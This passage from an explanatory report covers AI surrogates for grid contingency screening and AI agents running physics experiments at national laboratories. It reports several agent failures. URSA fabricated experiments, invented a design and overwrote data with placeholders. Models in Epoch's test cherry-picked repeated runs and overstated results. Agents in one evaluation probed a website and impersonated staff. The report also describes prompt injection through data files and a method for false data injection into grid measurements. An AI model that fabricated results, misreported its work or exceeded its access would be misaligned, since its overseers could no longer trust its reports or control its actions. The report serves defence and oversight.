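4. It runs full power flows on everything above that score.

If the surrogate's scores are bad, the program detects this from the sample and checks more cases, which takes more computing time but does not weaken the guarantee.

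On the stressed European grid, a conventional screen that relied on the linear formula skipped nearly all the cases, and 34% of those it skipped caused overloads. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. A threshold calibrated on past data was worse, at 67%. With the audit, about 1% of the unchecked cases caused overloads, but 47% of the full calculations still had to be run. Over three test grids, the method saved 29% to 75% of the work.

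Manoharan also tested what happens when a new controller changes how the grid runs. This is a known worry about *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a controller may move the grid into states that past operators avoided. The test used a conventional program that minimized cost and ignored contingencies, which raised the share of dangerous contingencies from 30% to 61%. The audited method kept the rate of dangerous contingencies among unchecked cases at about 4%, but saved only 16% of the calculations.

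The guarantee is weak because most of these tests required only 90% confidence that no more than 15% of the skipped cases were dangerous. In the illustrative example, only 0.2% of all contingencies are dangerous, so a program could skip every contingency and still meet that limit. Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take about 2,300 random checks with no violations, and would still allow around ten dangerous cases to be missed. Manoharan says the method does not replace full analysis where the rules require every credible contingency to be checked.

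*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) offers a guarantee for combinations of failures, which are too numerous to check fully. A model proposes combinations that are likely to be severe, and a power flow checks each one. If a proposal has at least a probability $p$ of being severe, the operator can choose an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing them and run

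$$B \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

checks. With $p$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, that is 90 checks. However, $\delta$ is the chance of missing *all* the severe combinations. Finding one of 20 satisfies the guarantee, which is enough to warn operators that the grid is vulnerable but not to tell them everything they need to fix.

### False measurements

Every check so far assumes that the operators know the present state of the grid. They get it from *state estimation*, which combines thousands of imperfect measurements into a consistent picture. In a simplified form,

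$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ is the list of measurements, $x$ the true state, $H$ a description of the grid and $e$ the measurement error. The software finds the state $\hat x$ that fits best and then looks at what remains, $z - H\hat x$. A large remainder means that at least one measurement is wrong.

In a *false data injection* attack, an attacker alters measurements but keeps them consistent with one another. Suppose a meter shows 100 megawatts entering a substation, and two others show 60 and 40 leaving it. If the attacker changes only the 60 to 80, the totals no longer match and the software detects the error. If the attacker also changes the 100 to 120, the totals match again. In general, adding $Hc$ to the measurements shifts the estimated state by $c$ and leaves the remainder unchanged. Operators might then overlook an overloaded line or reduce power on a healthy one.

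A physics check does not solve this problem, because it starts from the same false state as the surrogate. The defenses have to protect or cross-check the measurements:

- Utilities can authenticate messages from meters and secure a set of meters large enough to determine the state, so that an attacker cannot make a consistent change without touching one of them.
- Independent sensors on separate communications links give operators a second picture to compare.
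- Software can compare the estimate with forecasts and recent history, since demand at a substation rarely jumps by a fifth in a minute.
- Operators can slightly change settings on the grid and see whether the measurements respond as they should.

The attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid and control of several meters, so it is harder than ordinary sabotage. A learned detector may spot patterns that the fixed formula misses, but an attacker can try to fool it too, and it needs the same kind of testing as any other model.

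Puech and colleagues also tested GENCO on state estimation, using noisy and incomplete data in which up to a few readings in every ten or so, chosen at random, were wrong. It was more accurate than the conventional method on grids of 14 and 30 buses but generally less accurate on larger ones. It also gave an estimate whenever the conventional method failed to find one, with errors only about 11% larger than usual. That is useful when a storm knocks out sensors, but it could be a disadvantage after an attack, because operators can at least see from a failed calculation that something is wrong. Randomly chosen errors are also a much easier test than errors that an attacker has made consistent.

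### The department's assessment of AI risks

In April 2024, the department's office for energy cybersecurity published an assessment of AI's benefits and risks for critical energy infrastructure, as President Biden's executive order on AI had required. It sorted the risks into four categories. The examples here apply them to the grid.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Unintentional failure | A surrogate misjudges flows after a new line opens |
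| Attack on the AI | Someone corrupts the data that train a demand forecast |
| Hostile use of AI | Attackers use AI to find weaknesses in a utility's software |
| Compromised supply chain | A downloaded model or code library contains hidden malicious code |

The categories are useful because they call for different defenses. Better passwords can help prevent theft, but they would not have helped with any of GridSFM's errors, which more training data might have reduced.

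The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the AI-FORTS program into three pillars: defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and hardening the AI that runs or defends energy systems. The second pillar includes helping a utility keep operating while part of its system is compromised.

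AI-FORTS has no separate pillar for unintentional failure, the first category in 2024, although every failure found in tests of GENCO, GridSFM and LUMINA happened without an attacker. The program does promise that AI in energy systems will be "trustworthy, secure, and resilient", and its emphasis on security is understandable because that is the responsible office's main concern. The department would still need to cover unintentional failures somewhere, either in AI-FORTS or in the Genesis Mission's promised benchmarks.

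### What the reliability standards demand

NERC writes and enforces the mandatory reliability standards for the North American transmission grid. In comments to the department about AI, NERC said its authority in the United States comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which certified it in 2006. A 2024 NERC white paper treated AI in control rooms as support for human operators, who stay responsible for decisions. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so they can decide faster.

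The standards regulate tasks and the organizations that perform them, so they apply whatever software a utility uses.

| Standard | What it requires | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| TPL-001 | Planners study the loss of single components and many combinations every year | Skipping a required case needs a justification that an auditor will accept |
| TOP-001 | Transmission operators ensure a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes | The assessment has to continue if the AI fails |
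| PER-003 | Certified operators staff the control room | A person has to be able to judge the AI's advice |
| CIP series | Utilities protect computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes | AI that acts or advises in real time may fall under these rules, while a planning tool usually will not |
| EOP-005 and EOP-008 | Operators have plans for restarting the grid and for losing a control center | The plans have to work without the AI |

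In February 2026, FERC approved five more standards on data and models (Federal Register, 2026). One of them, MOD-033-3, covers validating models of the whole grid against its measured behavior. This matters for surrogates because they are trained on such models. If a utility's model has the wrong reactance for a line, a surrogate trained on it will reproduce the mistake, and a physics check that uses the same model won't detect the error.

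None of these requirements sets a maximum error for a surrogate or specifies how to test one. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) lists the first two as understanding AI and considering its use. The principles are advisory, so a utility that wants to use a surrogate in its control room still has to decide what evidence is enough.

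### Trials before use

The Department of Energy says that utilities have valuable data but a "low risk tolerance", and it offers the laboratories' test ranges as a solution. Idaho National Laboratory has the Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies has ARIES, a platform for testing energy systems together. On a range, engineers can disconnect a line, send false measurements or cut off communications to see how an AI tool responds, without affecting customers.

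A range is much smaller than a national grid, so good results there do not show that a model can handle 10,000 buses. It is best for testing how the software, equipment and people work together. A cautious utility could bring a screening tool into use in stages:

1. Replay recorded grid states, including past storms and near misses, and compare the tool's results with full calculations.
2. Test it on a range with deliberate faults and attacks, and practice switching it off.
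3. Run it in the control room alongside the full calculations without showing operators its results.
4. Show operators the results, but keep running the full calculations.
5. Reduce the full calculations for the types of contingency on which the tool has a good record.

The third stage can measure how many dangerous cases the tool misses. By the same rule as for GridFM's scenarios, the tool would have to catch about 300 dangerous cases in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%. The trial should cover at least a summer and a winter peak, because runs an hour apart contain mostly the same cases. Fifteen hourly runs with 20 dangerous cases each would therefore give far fewer than 300 different ones. A well-run grid should also have few dangerous contingencies on an ordinary day, so testers will need to add simulated ones.

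Software that changes grid settings by itself needs a further stage with a monitor and limits, like those for a learned reactor controller. The tool should return to an earlier stage after every major change to the grid or the model. This is particularly important after a new line opens, given the results for GENCO and GridSFM.

### Working without the AI

A utility has to keep enough conventional computing to run the full assessment without the surrogate. In the illustrative example, a full run of 10,000 checks takes 10,000 seconds on one processor, so the utility needs at least six processors to finish within the 30 minutes the standard allows. If managers cut the system to one processor because the surrogate needed only two minutes, losing the surrogate would leave operators without a full assessment for almost three hours.

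Operators also need to be able to work without the AI. Those who have only seen its short list of 119 cases may not know which of 10,000 to examine first when the tool is unavailable. They should regularly run a shift, or at least a realistic simulation, without it. Supervisors should record how long each task takes and what gets missed, to check whether the manual method is still fast enough for the present grid to serve as a fallback.

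Operators also need to know when to switch. Useful triggers include a load or grid layout outside the training range, a rising number of errors in the random checks, and disagreement between independent measurements. The surrogate's confidence is a weak trigger, because GridSFM's feasibility estimate did not flag the scenarios that the solver could not solve.

Grid settings changed on an AI's advice, such as an opened line or reduced output at a power plant, remain in place after the AI is switched off. Recovery therefore starts with stopping any further automatic changes, then estimating the state of the grid again from measurements that operators have reason to trust. Operators can then run a full set of contingencies and correct the most dangerous settings first. A log of which decisions relied on the AI, and on which version, makes this much quicker. Planners need the same log because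 a faulty surrogate model may have influenced studies for projects that are still years from construction.

To restart a grid after a blackout, operators bring back a few power plants, build small separate networks around them and gradually join these together. At first, almost every line is out of service and the load is far below normal. Each step adds a line, which is the kind of change that GENCO handled worst. A model trained on the normal grid should have no role in restoration unless engineers have also trained and tested it for that purpose.

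Before the AI returns to service, the utility should find out why it failed, install a copy of known origin and repeat the trials. After an attack, the utility also has to remove the false measurements from its archive so that the next version of the model isn't trained on them.

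## AI agents that run simulations and experiments

An AI agent acts on its own answers, sometimes for hours, whereas a surrogate model of the power grid gives its answer to an operator, who decides what to do with it. A goal of the Genesis Mission is for agents to take over much of the routine work of research. Three national laboratories have already described agents that run simulations or operate X-ray instruments. People still check the agents' work, but usually after many steps instead of after each one.

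### From a request to a simulation

URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, is an open-source set of agents from Los Alamos. Each combines ordinary program code with a language model that has its own instructions. Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025), in *URSA*, describe how the agents turn a request into results:

1. A scientist types a request and puts any data in a folder called the workspace.
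2. The planning agent drafts a list of steps. A second call to the model criticizes the draft, and the two repeat until the critic approves or the allowed rounds run out.
3. A third call rewrites the plan as a structured list, in which every step has expected outputs and criteria for success.
4. The execution agent works through the list. It writes programs and runs commands, including commands that start a physics simulation.
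5. If a program fails, the agent receives the error message, edits the code and tries again.
6. The agent summarizes the work for the scientist or for the next agent.

Other agents search the web, summarize papers, or debate a hypothesis, with one agent proposing it, another criticizing it and a third playing a competitor. An agent that operates an instrument works in much the same way, but it sends some of its commands to a control system.

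In the most demanding demonstration, URSA designed a capsule for laser fusion, in which lasers crush a small pellet of fuel. The agent chose the thicknesses of five layers, ran a simulation called Helios, checked the neutron count and tried again. Its first design produced no neutrons, but it passed the target of $10^{17}$ in fewer than ten runs. The standard method, Bayesian optimization, fits a surrogate to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. It needed 68 runs in one trial, including 50 starting runs. In four trials with fewer starting runs, the best result was 47 runs.

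The comparison is a little unequal because URSA began with the text of a published paper on similar capsules. But the ability to use such papers is arguably the main advantage of a language model. A bigger limitation is that Helios is one-dimensional, so it treats the capsule as perfectly round throughout the implosion. URSA's best design is therefore only a candidate for a more detailed simulation.

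Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) rates URSA at technology readiness level 5, which means developers have tested prototype components in an operational environment. Researchers can already connect URSA to the Genesis Mission's gateway for commercial models by following DOE's *URSA Setup Reference Card* (2026).

### Invented experiments and overwritten data

Grosskopf and colleagues also published a list of URSA's failures, which is at least as useful as the demonstrations.

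When researchers asked URSA for alloys that perform well at very low temperatures, its planning agent included steps for making and testing metal samples. URSA has no laboratory, but its execution agent reported finishing these steps and finding excellent properties. The researchers told it several times that it could not do experiments, but it kept reporting them.

In another run, the link to Helios was broken. The agent noted the problem, then produced a summary with a plausible graph of its progress and an invented best design. In a third run, the agent's code failed to read a file of results from 484 Helios runs. The agent replaced the file with placeholder data in the right format instead of fixing the code, but the researchers had a backup.

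The execution agent's instructions had prohibited placeholder data and included the words "Only real data!" An instruction to a language model is therefore a weak safeguard. The automatic safety check was also weak. Before each command, URSA prompted a language model to judge whether the command was safe, but the prompt included an instruction to assume that Python programs were safe because they came from a trusted source. The agent had usually written those programs itself, so a script that deleted data could pass the check.

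These tests used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably invent experiments less often. In April 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* still listed better handling of errors and hallucinations as future work.

### Agents at two X-ray sources

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator whose electrons give off intense X-rays. The X-rays travel down *beamlines* to separate experiments. At Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, more than 40 beamlines share one electron beam, and any interruption typically means at least half an hour of lost time.

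*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that an agent ran on the accelerator itself. The experiment tested whether the electron beam depended on the direction in which certain magnets had moved. These magnets have an adjustable gap and affect both the X-rays and the electron beam. A user asked the agent to look up the range of each gap over the past three days, move each magnet through that range and back in 30 steps, and measure the height of the beam at every step.

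The agent found the right control channels, wrote the scripts, ran the scan and plotted the results, which showed no significant dependence on direction. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. By default, the agent could only read data. An operator had to approve any command that changed a setting, and the scripts ran in an isolated environment after an automatic code check. Hellert and colleagues describe this one task in detail and give no failure rate, so their paper is good evidence that an agent can do the job but weak evidence of how often it would go wrong.

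A newer experiment at Brookhaven provides much more information about errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code to map how tiny rods line up in a thin film. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the images, chose the next spot to measure and plotted the results. One scientist supervised them for more than 50 hours over three sessions.

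Setting up a basic experiment of this kind used to take about six hours and usually required three experts. With the agents, one scientist did it in about two hours. The scientist also requested 23 changes to the method, and the first measurement under the new settings typically came 22 minutes after the request. The agents sent commands through the beamline's usual control software and a separate bridge program that could be stopped at any time.

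Luthra and colleagues kept every message and used a language model to trace who made, caught and fixed each error. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the session. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

A person who understands the experiment is still useful for catching mistakes the agents miss. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. The agents also caught human mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

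The audit could count only the errors that somebody caught. Uncaught errors could have ended up in the map of the film. The study also covers only one scientist at one beamline.

Self-driving laboratories often use a learned surrogate model to choose the next measurement, but the surrogate may be unreliable on a new material or device. Zhiyuan Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?*, tested surrogates that predict the size of droplets in tiny channels. Error bars meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 91% on familiar data but only 55% on data from other publications. After up to 20 new measurements, surrogates became usable again in 90% of the tests on a new laboratory but only 40% of those on a new device. Zhang replayed published data rather than running a laboratory, but the results suggest reserving some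 instrument time to check the surrogate before letting it choose measurements.

### Wrong conclusions, damage and misuse of access

An agent can cause three kinds of harm, and each needs its own defenses.

An agent can obey every rule and still reach a *wrong scientific conclusion*. If the grid error at Brookhaven had gone unnoticed, no equipment would have been damaged, but the map would have been coarser than the scientist believed. Isolating the agent from other computers does not prevent such errors. The remedy is to compare its conclusion with measurements, preferably made by another method.

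*Damage to equipment or data* can occur even when an agent's science is sound. For example, a correct plan to scan a magnet can still dump the electron beam if the magnet moves too fast. Overwritten files are easy to restore from a backup, but a unique sample left too long in an X-ray beam or a lost day of beam time is not easy to replace.

*Misuse of access* means using permissions for something that nobody authorized, whether an attacker causes it or the agent does it unprompted. OpenAI disclosed several cases in 2026 in which its agents exceeded their instructions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. At a national laboratory, an agent using a scientist's account could reach everything the scientist can, including export-controlled data unrelated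 to the task.

One kind of harm can lead to another. An agent that wrongly concludes that a magnet is stuck might push it harder.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks are risky even if each step is reliable. If every step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $p^n$. For 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

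The task therefore fails almost two times out of three, unless something catches the errors. If checks catch and repair a share $c$ of them, the chance of success rises to

$$\left[1 - 0.01(1-c)\right]^{100}.$$

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Even if half the errors are caught, the task still fails about two times in five. The timing of checks also matters. Suppose a check can perfectly detect whether any step so far has failed, but not which one. With a single check at the end, the agent has to repeat all 100 steps after a failure and runs about 273 steps on average before it succeeds. With a check every ten steps, it repeats only the last ten and needs about 111 steps on average.

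URSA can save its state and restart from an earlier point, although Grosskopf and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests. Restarting works well for simulations, but in a physical experiment the sample may have changed, so checks should come before steps that cannot be repeated.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the agent reads the wrong data folder in step 3, every later step may run correctly on the wrong data. Many errors are also harmless, but the calculation is still a useful warning against judging an agent by its success on short tasks.

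### Reports that overstate the results

A scientist who cannot check every step will rely on the agent's own summary, and summaries are often too favorable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen that method, and each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

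The legitimate part of Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain at similar training times, and the legitimate part of Fable's did not improve performance. Both models implied success in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the good ones, although they acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable wrote in its notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

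Because results vary by chance, readers who see only the best of several runs may think an ineffective method works. If a method has no effect and the scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average.

Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. Either way, a laboratory needs somebody to check each result against the original runs.

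Other work also suggests that agents exaggerate, although one test of AI research does not show how often they do so in physics. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which most papers written by leading agents contained results that did not trace back to the logs. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a separate test in which agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They finished the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

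Newer models are better at many of these tasks, but Epoch AI found in November that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real work to the standard it sets for an employee. One partial remedy is to stop agents from grading their own work. Luthra and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues had a second agent score each result on data the first agent had not seen, and a third compare every claimed gain with the record of how the first agent obtained it.

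### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

If agents can produce results faster than people can check them, research may no longer depend mainly on how quickly scientists think. Nathan DeBardeleben, a Los Alamos researcher who helped to develop URSA, makes this argument in an October 2026 paper. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, starts from a deliberately hypothetical premise, that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Hypotheses, code and analyses would then be plentiful. Four things would stay scarce:

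- *Selection*, or deciding which questions deserve an experiment.
- *Physical access* to instruments, materials and samples.
- *Validation*, or finding out which claims the evidence supports.
- *Accountable authority*, meaning a person or institution that can accept a risk and answer for the outcome.

His example is a search for a material that survives extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The program picks six of those to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two, and generating another 10,000 candidates would not make room for more.

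The Berkeley experiment illustrates the limit. Suppose writing the scripts by hand took four hours and the measurement took one. An agent that wrote the scripts instantly would cut the total from five hours to one, a fivefold speedup. Better AI could not shorten it further unless the measurement itself changed.

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Choosing experiments and checking results also involve reasoning, so better AI should make them easier too. He replies that reasoning cannot supply everything these tasks need. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority has to come from an institution. An agent can analyze the risk of running a reactor experiment, but someone else has to accept that risk and take responsibility if the experiment goes wrong.

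The reply is convincing about missing measurements and authority but weaker about validation, much of which consists of finding mistakes in existing data and code. A test that Clark describes in a newsletter partly supports both sides. Agents had to work out how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those cases reliably, which suggests that AI is getting better at checking simulations. But the agents started with one experiment and could design four more, and without any measurements they would have had nothing to compare the simulator with.

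Checking also has to keep up with production as AI makes both easier. Suppose agents produce 500 results a week and a laboratory can check 50. If AI doubles both numbers, the laboratory still checks only 10% of the results.

DeBardeleben's conclusion favors his employer because it makes national laboratories more important. He concedes that they have no such advantage in mathematics that uses only public information and runs entirely on a computer. He also warns that if agents do all the routine work, young scientists may never develop the judgment to notice a strange result. The scientist who spotted the 0.05 mm grid at Brookhaven used that kind of judgment.

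### Safeguards in use and safeguards proposed

The Berkeley agent runs on Osprey, a framework that makes complete plans in advance, allows optional human oversight and saves checkpoints for recovery (*Osprey*, 2025). Several accelerators now use it, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). Where an accelerator lets the agent change settings, the software checks each change against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limit. URSA leaves more of these safeguards to its users.

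| Safeguard | In use | Only advised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Read-only default at Berkeley, channel limits in Osprey, web tools off by default in URSA | Separate computer or account for URSA, list of permitted websites |
| Hardware limits independent of the agent | One-way data link at Purdue's reactor, which protects it from its digital twin | Physical limits designed for the worst command an agent could send |
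| Approval before irreversible steps | Operator approves every change of settings at Berkeley | Experts guiding URSA in real time |
| Protection against hidden instructions | Restricted web access, which is only a partial defense | Keeping the agent that reads outside text away from powerful tools |
| Complete provenance | Logs and notebooks at Berkeley, all messages at Brookhaven | Logs for URSA that do not depend on its language model |

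Limits on individual channels don't prevent dangerous combinations of settings. Three magnets can each stay within range but together steer the beam into a wall. Two agents working at once can also distort each other's results, for example if one tunes the beam while the other measures a magnet's effect on it. Brookhaven's control software queues commands to an instrument. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production* notes that the accelerator has looser control over simultaneous sessions and will need explicit rules as agents become more independent.

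The Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *URSA* suggests running the URSA software in a virtual machine or under a separate account, and tells users they have a duty to use it responsibly. Some busy scientists will skip the extra setup. A laboratory could instead supply a restricted workspace with a copy of the data, so that the easiest way to run URSA is also safe.

Hardware limits matter because a software limit can contain a bug or a wrong setting. Accelerators generally have hard-wired interlocks that shut off the beam under dangerous conditions, whatever the control software commands. Hellert and colleagues describe only software controls and approvals for their agent, so they provide no evidence of how well these work with hardware interlocks. Interlocks protect people and the machine, but a delicate sample needs separate protection, which a simple timer could provide by closing the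 X-ray shutter after a fixed dose.

Approval works only if the person can judge the request. The Berkeley scan moves each magnet about 60 times, and an operator who had to approve every movement would soon stop reading the requests. It is better for the operator to approve the whole scan once, with its range and speed clearly displayed, and for the agent to ask again only before going outside those limits. DeBardeleben cites a warning from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of agent actions can turn review into routine approval. He wants controls outside the agent that can pause it at machine speed until a person has reviewed its actions.

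Protection against hidden instructions is the least developed area. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it can mistake one for the other. An attacker could add a sentence to a web page or a dataset's notes that tells any AI reading it to upload the contents of the workspace. URSA passes one agent's output into the next agent's prompt, so an instruction the research agent picks up could reach the execution agent, which can run commands. The papers on URSA and the two X-ray sources report no test of such an attack.

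Turning off web tools does not protect against a malicious file that a colleague shares. A stronger defense is to let the agent that reads outside material return only numbers or choices from a fixed list, and to give it no other tools. Laboratories could test their agents by planting a harmless instruction, such as to create an empty folder, in a data file and checking whether the agent creates it.

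Provenance records have to start with the agent's first action. Kalinin and colleagues, cited by Luthra and colleagues, found that the reasons for past decisions on microscopes could not be fully recovered from instrument records. A complete record would include the request, the model version, every command and approval, the raw data, and any runs that failed or that the agent did not report. With such a record, a reviewer could have counted the repeated training runs in Epoch's test. An agent that can overwrite 484 simulation results can also overwrite a log, so the record has to be stored where the agent cannot change it.
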